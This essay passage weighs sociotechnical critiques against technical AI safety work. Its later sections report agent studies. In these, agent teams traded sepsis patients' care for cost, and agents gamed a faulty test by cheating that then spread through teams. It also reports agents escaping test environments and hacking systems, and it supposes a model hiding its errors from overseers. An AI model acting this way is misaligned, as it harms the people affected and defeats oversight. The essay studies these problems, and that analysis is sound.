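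The machine-learning researcher David Krueger rejected the purely technical view most clearly, telling an audience of safety researchers in *Sociotechnical AI safety* (2023) that "AI safety is not purely a technical problem". One reason he gave was that a developer keeps the profits from a risky system while everyone shares the danger. He imagined a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars but had a one in a million chance of killing everybody. Among eight billion people, that risk amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, almost none of which the owner would have to weigh against the profit.

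Krueger also argued that better alignment could make matters worse for a time. Nobody has much reason to release a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes profitable before it becomes trustworthy, which tempts companies to release it in that state. Krueger called this the "ditch of danger". Even perfect alignment would leave open whose wishes the system should follow. If it obeyed only its developer, power would be extremely concentrated, and if it obeyed every user, the result might be close to anarchy.

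In the same talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger conceded to the critics that technical researchers should do far more to support governance, and that nobody in the safety community seemed to understand the AI ethics community very well.

In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Andrew Critch (2024), also an AI researcher, explains why the purely technical view is attractive. He describes a strong wish among people like himself to find a field that is sure to help humanity, so that they need not worry about corporate ethics or geopolitics. He replies that "no such field exists" and that technical alignment is no exception. He thought the mistake was common enough among his colleagues to be worth correcting on one of their main forums.

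Some researchers have since tried to bring the two sides together. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (2025), by Curtis, Iyer and colleagues including the AI safety researchers Krueger and Victoria Krakovna, cites Lazar and Nelson. It proposes to extend AI safety work by studying AI systems as parts of larger sociotechnical systems.

Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's 2025 literature review counts against a different complaint, that the field cares only about human extinction. They reviewed mainly peer-reviewed research and found a great deal of safety work on practical problems in existing systems. But the review doesn't show that the field has paid enough attention to institutions, because two of the areas they highlighted, defending models against inputs designed to fool them and working out how models function internally, are technical.

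AI companies ask the public for advice, but may use the answers only to adjust a model. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Valenzuela and Harding report that a model trained on the public's rules performed as well as one trained on the developer's and showed slightly less bias on a standard test. This exercise gave the public influence over how the model behaved, but no say in whether the company should release it.

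The purely technical view is largely a straw man as a description of what leading safety researchers believe, but it is a fairer description of where much of the field's effort goes, and Krueger's concessions support that. The reply doesn't refute Lazar and Nelson's complaint about research priorities, because a field can neglect institutions even if no one in it thinks they are unimportant.

### Gradual disempowerment

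Some safety researchers have gone further and made institutions the main source of danger. In 2025, Jan Kulveit, Krueger and four colleagues described "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose control of society without a sudden takeover by machines. They argue that as AI replaces human workers and decision-makers, companies and governments come to depend less on people and slowly stop serving them, and that AI-generated material changes culture in a similar way. It is hard to accuse these researchers of looking only at models, since the threat they describe comes through the economy, culture and the state.

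Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, nevertheless calls such scenarios "essentially technologically deterministic" in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He examines this scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms accumulate until society collapses. The feedback loops in both only make the danger worse, and people hardly organise, strike or rebel. Jedlička expects much more resistance, and expects AI to develop differently in the United States, Europe and China because their institutions differ.

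Jedlička draws on the history of technology without citing Thomas Hughes, but one of his predictions closely resembles Hughes's idea of technological momentum. He imagines that people whose livelihoods depend on AI, from company owners to service workers, could form a political bloc that defends the system and helps it grow. People who had lost their jobs or independence might form an opposing bloc.

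Jedlička's charge of determinism is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues rely on economic and political incentives, which are social causes, so they don't claim that technology develops by its own logic. Jedlička uses "determinism" more broadly, for any scenario that gives technical momentum too much weight. His better point is that Kulveit and colleagues left out opposition that could slow or redirect the process.

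Jedlička's historical examples are less convincing. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, but he admits that the direct effects were often short-lived. He also cites the Gauge Act of 1846, by which Parliament settled a dispute over the width of British railway tracks. That law shows that governments can choose between versions of a technology, but not that they can stop a technology that many powerful people want.

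Kulveit and colleagues also considered revolt, too briefly in Jedlička's view, and assumed that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. The disagreement depends largely on whether people would keep any bargaining power. Strikes work because employers need workers, and rebellions sometimes succeed because soldiers refuse to fire. If AI replaced both workers and soldiers, past resistance would be a poor guide to what people could achieve.

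## Does the argument show that technical work cannot make AI safe?

A researcher can agree with Krueger and Critch that institutions matter and still ask whether the critics have shown that technical work cannot make AI safe. The critics argue that harm from AI depends on technical and social elements together, such as a model's errors and the people who check for them. They also argue that changing one element changes the rest, so a better model may alter how carefully people check it. They conclude that no property of a model can guarantee safety by itself.

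The first premise is enough for that conclusion, because if harm also depends on the people using a model, no fact about the model alone can rule harm out. The second premise supports the more worrying claim that improving a model could leave people worse off. The argument needs the categories "technical" and "social", so neither premise requires the boldest reading of the seamless web, which would abolish them. Neither premise shows that technical work can't make AI safer, since a change can reduce harm without guaranteeing that none will occur.

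### Reliable parts and unsafe systems

Roel Dobbe gave the fullest version of the argument in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the first International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had published about a week earlier. Dobbe relied on system safety, an engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and organisations. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field, defines system safety as the management of hazards, conditions that could lead to an accident. Its engineers set safety goals for the whole system before working out what each component must do. They can't begin with the AI model, because what it must do depends on where people will use it.

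The 2025 report's glossary defined the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". Its definition of a system included models, user interfaces and content filters, but left out the user. Dobbe objected that this narrow boundary hides possible remedies, such as training staff, changing their procedures or banning a use. The criticism is fair, although Dobbe acknowledged that the glossary's examples, which included use for "nefarious purposes", already involved more than the model. The experts had also recommended system safety approaches in the body of the report, though not in its summary.

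Dobbe mainly argued that the experts had confused safety with reliability, which is how consistently a component does what its designers specified. High reliability is not sufficient for safety. A facial-recognition system can work perfectly and still help someone with malicious intent single out a group of people, and better accuracy makes that harm worse. High reliability is also not always necessary for safety. AI weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but real-time measurements can correct them and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather.

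The forecasting example proves less than the facial-recognition one. Flights stay safe despite a bad forecast because other parts of the system, including the instruments that take the measurements, are dependable. A system can tolerate an unreliable part if a more reliable one catches its mistakes, but not if every part is unreliable. When a model acts on its own, faster than anyone can check, there may be nothing to catch its mistakes.

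Dobbe also concluded that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and suggested that many safety-critical settings should use simpler models. Dobbe's argument rests partly on what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". Software has few of the physical constraints that limit a bridge or an engine, so people keep adding to it until nobody understands what it should do. That is a good reason for a hospital to prefer a simple tool. But the argument doesn't show that safe general-purpose AI is an oxymoron, because some changes to a model reduce harm in many settings at once. For example, a model that never learned how to make a pathogen is less likely to teach anyone to make one, wherever they use it.

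*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the next edition of the experts' report, contains evidence for both sides. It supports Dobbe's premise, stating that effective technical safeguards do not ensure safety on their own because developers adopt and apply them differently. It adds that risks arise both from a model "in isolation" and from its interactions with people, organisations and institutions.

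Its chapter on open-weight models gives an example. Anyone can download these models' weights, the learned numbers that determine their behaviour. A safeguard that makes a model refuse dangerous requests is much easier to remove once the weights are public, and the developer can't recall the copies. How well the safeguard protects people therefore depends on a company's decision about release. But the chapter also describes a technical remedy. Removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective at preventing malicious retraining as defences that developers add later, though the model may lose some useful abilities.

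Boeing's 737 MAX shows how evidence about a component can mislead. *Unsafe at any AUC*, by Joshua Kroll and three colleagues, describes how business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker, the KC-46, was enough evidence of its safety. But the 737 MAX version differed in important ways, and nobody told the pilots. A series of fatal accidents followed, and the whole fleet was out of service for well over a year. Kroll and colleagues see a similar mistake in AI when developers treat a good benchmark score as proof of safety.

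But the case is a poor argument against technical work. Some of the safety work that Boeing suppressed would presumably have been technical, such as studying how the subsystem behaved in its new surroundings. Boeing neglected this work because of commercial pressure, and the accidents show that it was needed.

### When a better model does more harm

An example with invented numbers shows how improving a model could increase harm. Suppose that a model makes recommendations and staff check each one. Let e be the share of cases in which the model makes an error, and m the share of those errors that staff miss. If every missed error causes harm, and staff add no errors of their own, the share of cases that end in harm is:

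H = e × m

Suppose a model errs in 1% of cases and staff miss 10% of its errors, so 100 in every 100,000 cases end in harm. Developers then halve the error rate to 0.5%. If staff checked as carefully as before, the number of harmful cases would fall to 50. Instead, they come to trust the model, check less carefully, and miss 40% of its errors. The number of harmful cases rises to 200, even though a test of the model alone would show half as many errors.

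The same formula shows when this can't happen. Halving the errors still reduces harm as long as staff miss fewer than 20% of the remaining errors. If developers cut the error rate below 0.1%, harm would be lower than it was originally even if nobody checked anything. A large enough technical improvement therefore outweighs any loss of care. But total harm could still increase if managers gave the trusted model ten times as many cases, or more dangerous decisions.

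The 40% is made up, but people do relax when they trust a machine. *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny. Kroll and colleagues cite research from 1983 which found that people make poor backups for automation, because those who aren't in active control become complacent and lose track of what is happening. In 2018 the software in an Uber self-driving car failed to recognise a person with a bicycle, and the car killed them. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues regard this as part of a pattern in which designers give people a job they are bad at and then blame them for failing.

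### Teams of AI agents

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested the first premise in *Aligning AI Teams* by using the same model and changing the group around it. They studied AI agents, systems that can use tools and act with little supervision. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In some runs, one agent did all the work. In others, a manager agent divided it among eight coders, all using the same model. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

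The agents had two goals that they could not both meet. They were supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, when treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The final test had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis. On that budget, a program could treat at most 14 patients:

14 × $4,000 + 86 × $500 = $99,000

It would therefore miss at least half of the sepsis cases, so the agents had to decide how far to put patients before money.

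Teams tended to favour money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 points or less for the other two. In a second task, agents built a program to recommend popular news articles while avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Developers could not have predicted how a team would behave by testing one agent, or even by testing a team on a different task.

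Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the job, so they were less likely to test the finished program or to fix it when they noticed it would harm patients. In the sepsis task, 84% of the gap disappeared when the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. This is a correlation, and in the news task it held consistently for only one model.

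Group chats and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a safety specification written by the manager with a safety lead, a coder who was responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions were not to cheat on the tests, and to stop and explain if the agent could not finish the task as specified.

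When agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. When they saw that a teammate had cheated and that the automatic checker had accepted the result, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Catching the cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them went on to cheat. Warnings from honest agents helped more, but mostly when the checker had not accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the team's record showed no verdict on the earlier cheat, and 82% did if it showed that the cheat had been accepted.

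Vaid also placed a single cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, they provide better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

Both studies support the premise that behaviour depends on more than the model. But the model also mattered in Vaid's study. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Differences in training may partly explain this, though Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

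The experiments don't test the critics' larger claim about institutions. Every group consisted of AI agents, so nobody had a job to lose or shareholders to satisfy, and no regulator could step in. The remedies also don't divide neatly into organisational and technical work. Appointing a safety lead is an idea from human organisations, but Srinivasan and colleagues did it by changing the instructions to a piece of software, which counts as technical AI safety if that term includes work on the software around a model. The experiments are better evidence against testing models one at a time than against technical work in general.

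### Is technical work still necessary?

Technical work can be insufficient and still be necessary. Kroll and colleagues, like Lazar, accept this. They write that properties such as robustness and good benchmark performance are "necessary for responsible design" and that they do not dismiss technical improvements.

Blaming everything around a machine can even protect its maker. *Unsafe at any AUC* takes its title from *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about car safety. The car industry had blamed crashes on reckless drivers, traffic enforcement and road design, and Nader wanted carmakers to share the responsibility. An AI company could similarly blame careless users for harm that a better model would have prevented. This is one reason Dobbe wants developers to take responsibility for malfunctions they can foresee.

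The argument doesn't show that technical work deserves a lower priority either. In the formula H = e × m, halving the model's errors reduces harm as much as halving the share of them that staff miss, if the other number stays the same. Which to work on first depends on how hard each is to change and how much they affect each other.

The evidence for social remedies also has gaps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes efforts to make society more resilient to AI, such as media literacy programmes and plans for responding to incidents, as "uneven and largely untested". Kroll and colleagues are similarly cautious about organisational fixes, warning that documentation can become a ritual and that appointing a devil's advocate has limited effects when colleagues know the dissent isn't sincere. Some companies, such as large internet platforms, do better by setting limits on service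 failures in advance and delaying new features when failures exceed those limits. This works only if managers accept the delay.

AI may also differ from the machines in earlier accidents. The people in those systems had aims of their own, but the technical components mostly did not. The rubber seal that failed in the cold on the space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, had no aims that could lead it to evade inspection. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their AI agents left test environments and hacked other systems. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Union might soon investigate.

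Kroll and colleagues deny that AI is too novel for traditional safety methods, and regard surprising behaviour as normal in complex, poorly understood systems. They may be right about most accidents. But if a model hid its errors, staff might miss nearly all of them, however carefully they checked. In the formula, m would then approach 100%, and harm would depend almost entirely on how often the model went wrong. An organisation could still limit what the model could do, or decide not to use it. But using it safely for anything important would require making it more trustworthy or detecting what it hid, and both are technical problems.

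Hughes's idea of the reverse salient, the lagging part that holds back a system, suggests another reason to give technical work priority in some cases, though Hughes did not apply it to AI safety. Even if every part of a system depends on the others, one part can still deserve most of the effort. Which part depends on the goal. In a hospital where tired staff approve whatever a model recommends, the lagging part may be staffing. For a company that wants to give an agent control of its computers, it may be the lack of a reliable way to predict what the agent will do. The magnetic compass that Sperry replaced was also a technical reverse salient.
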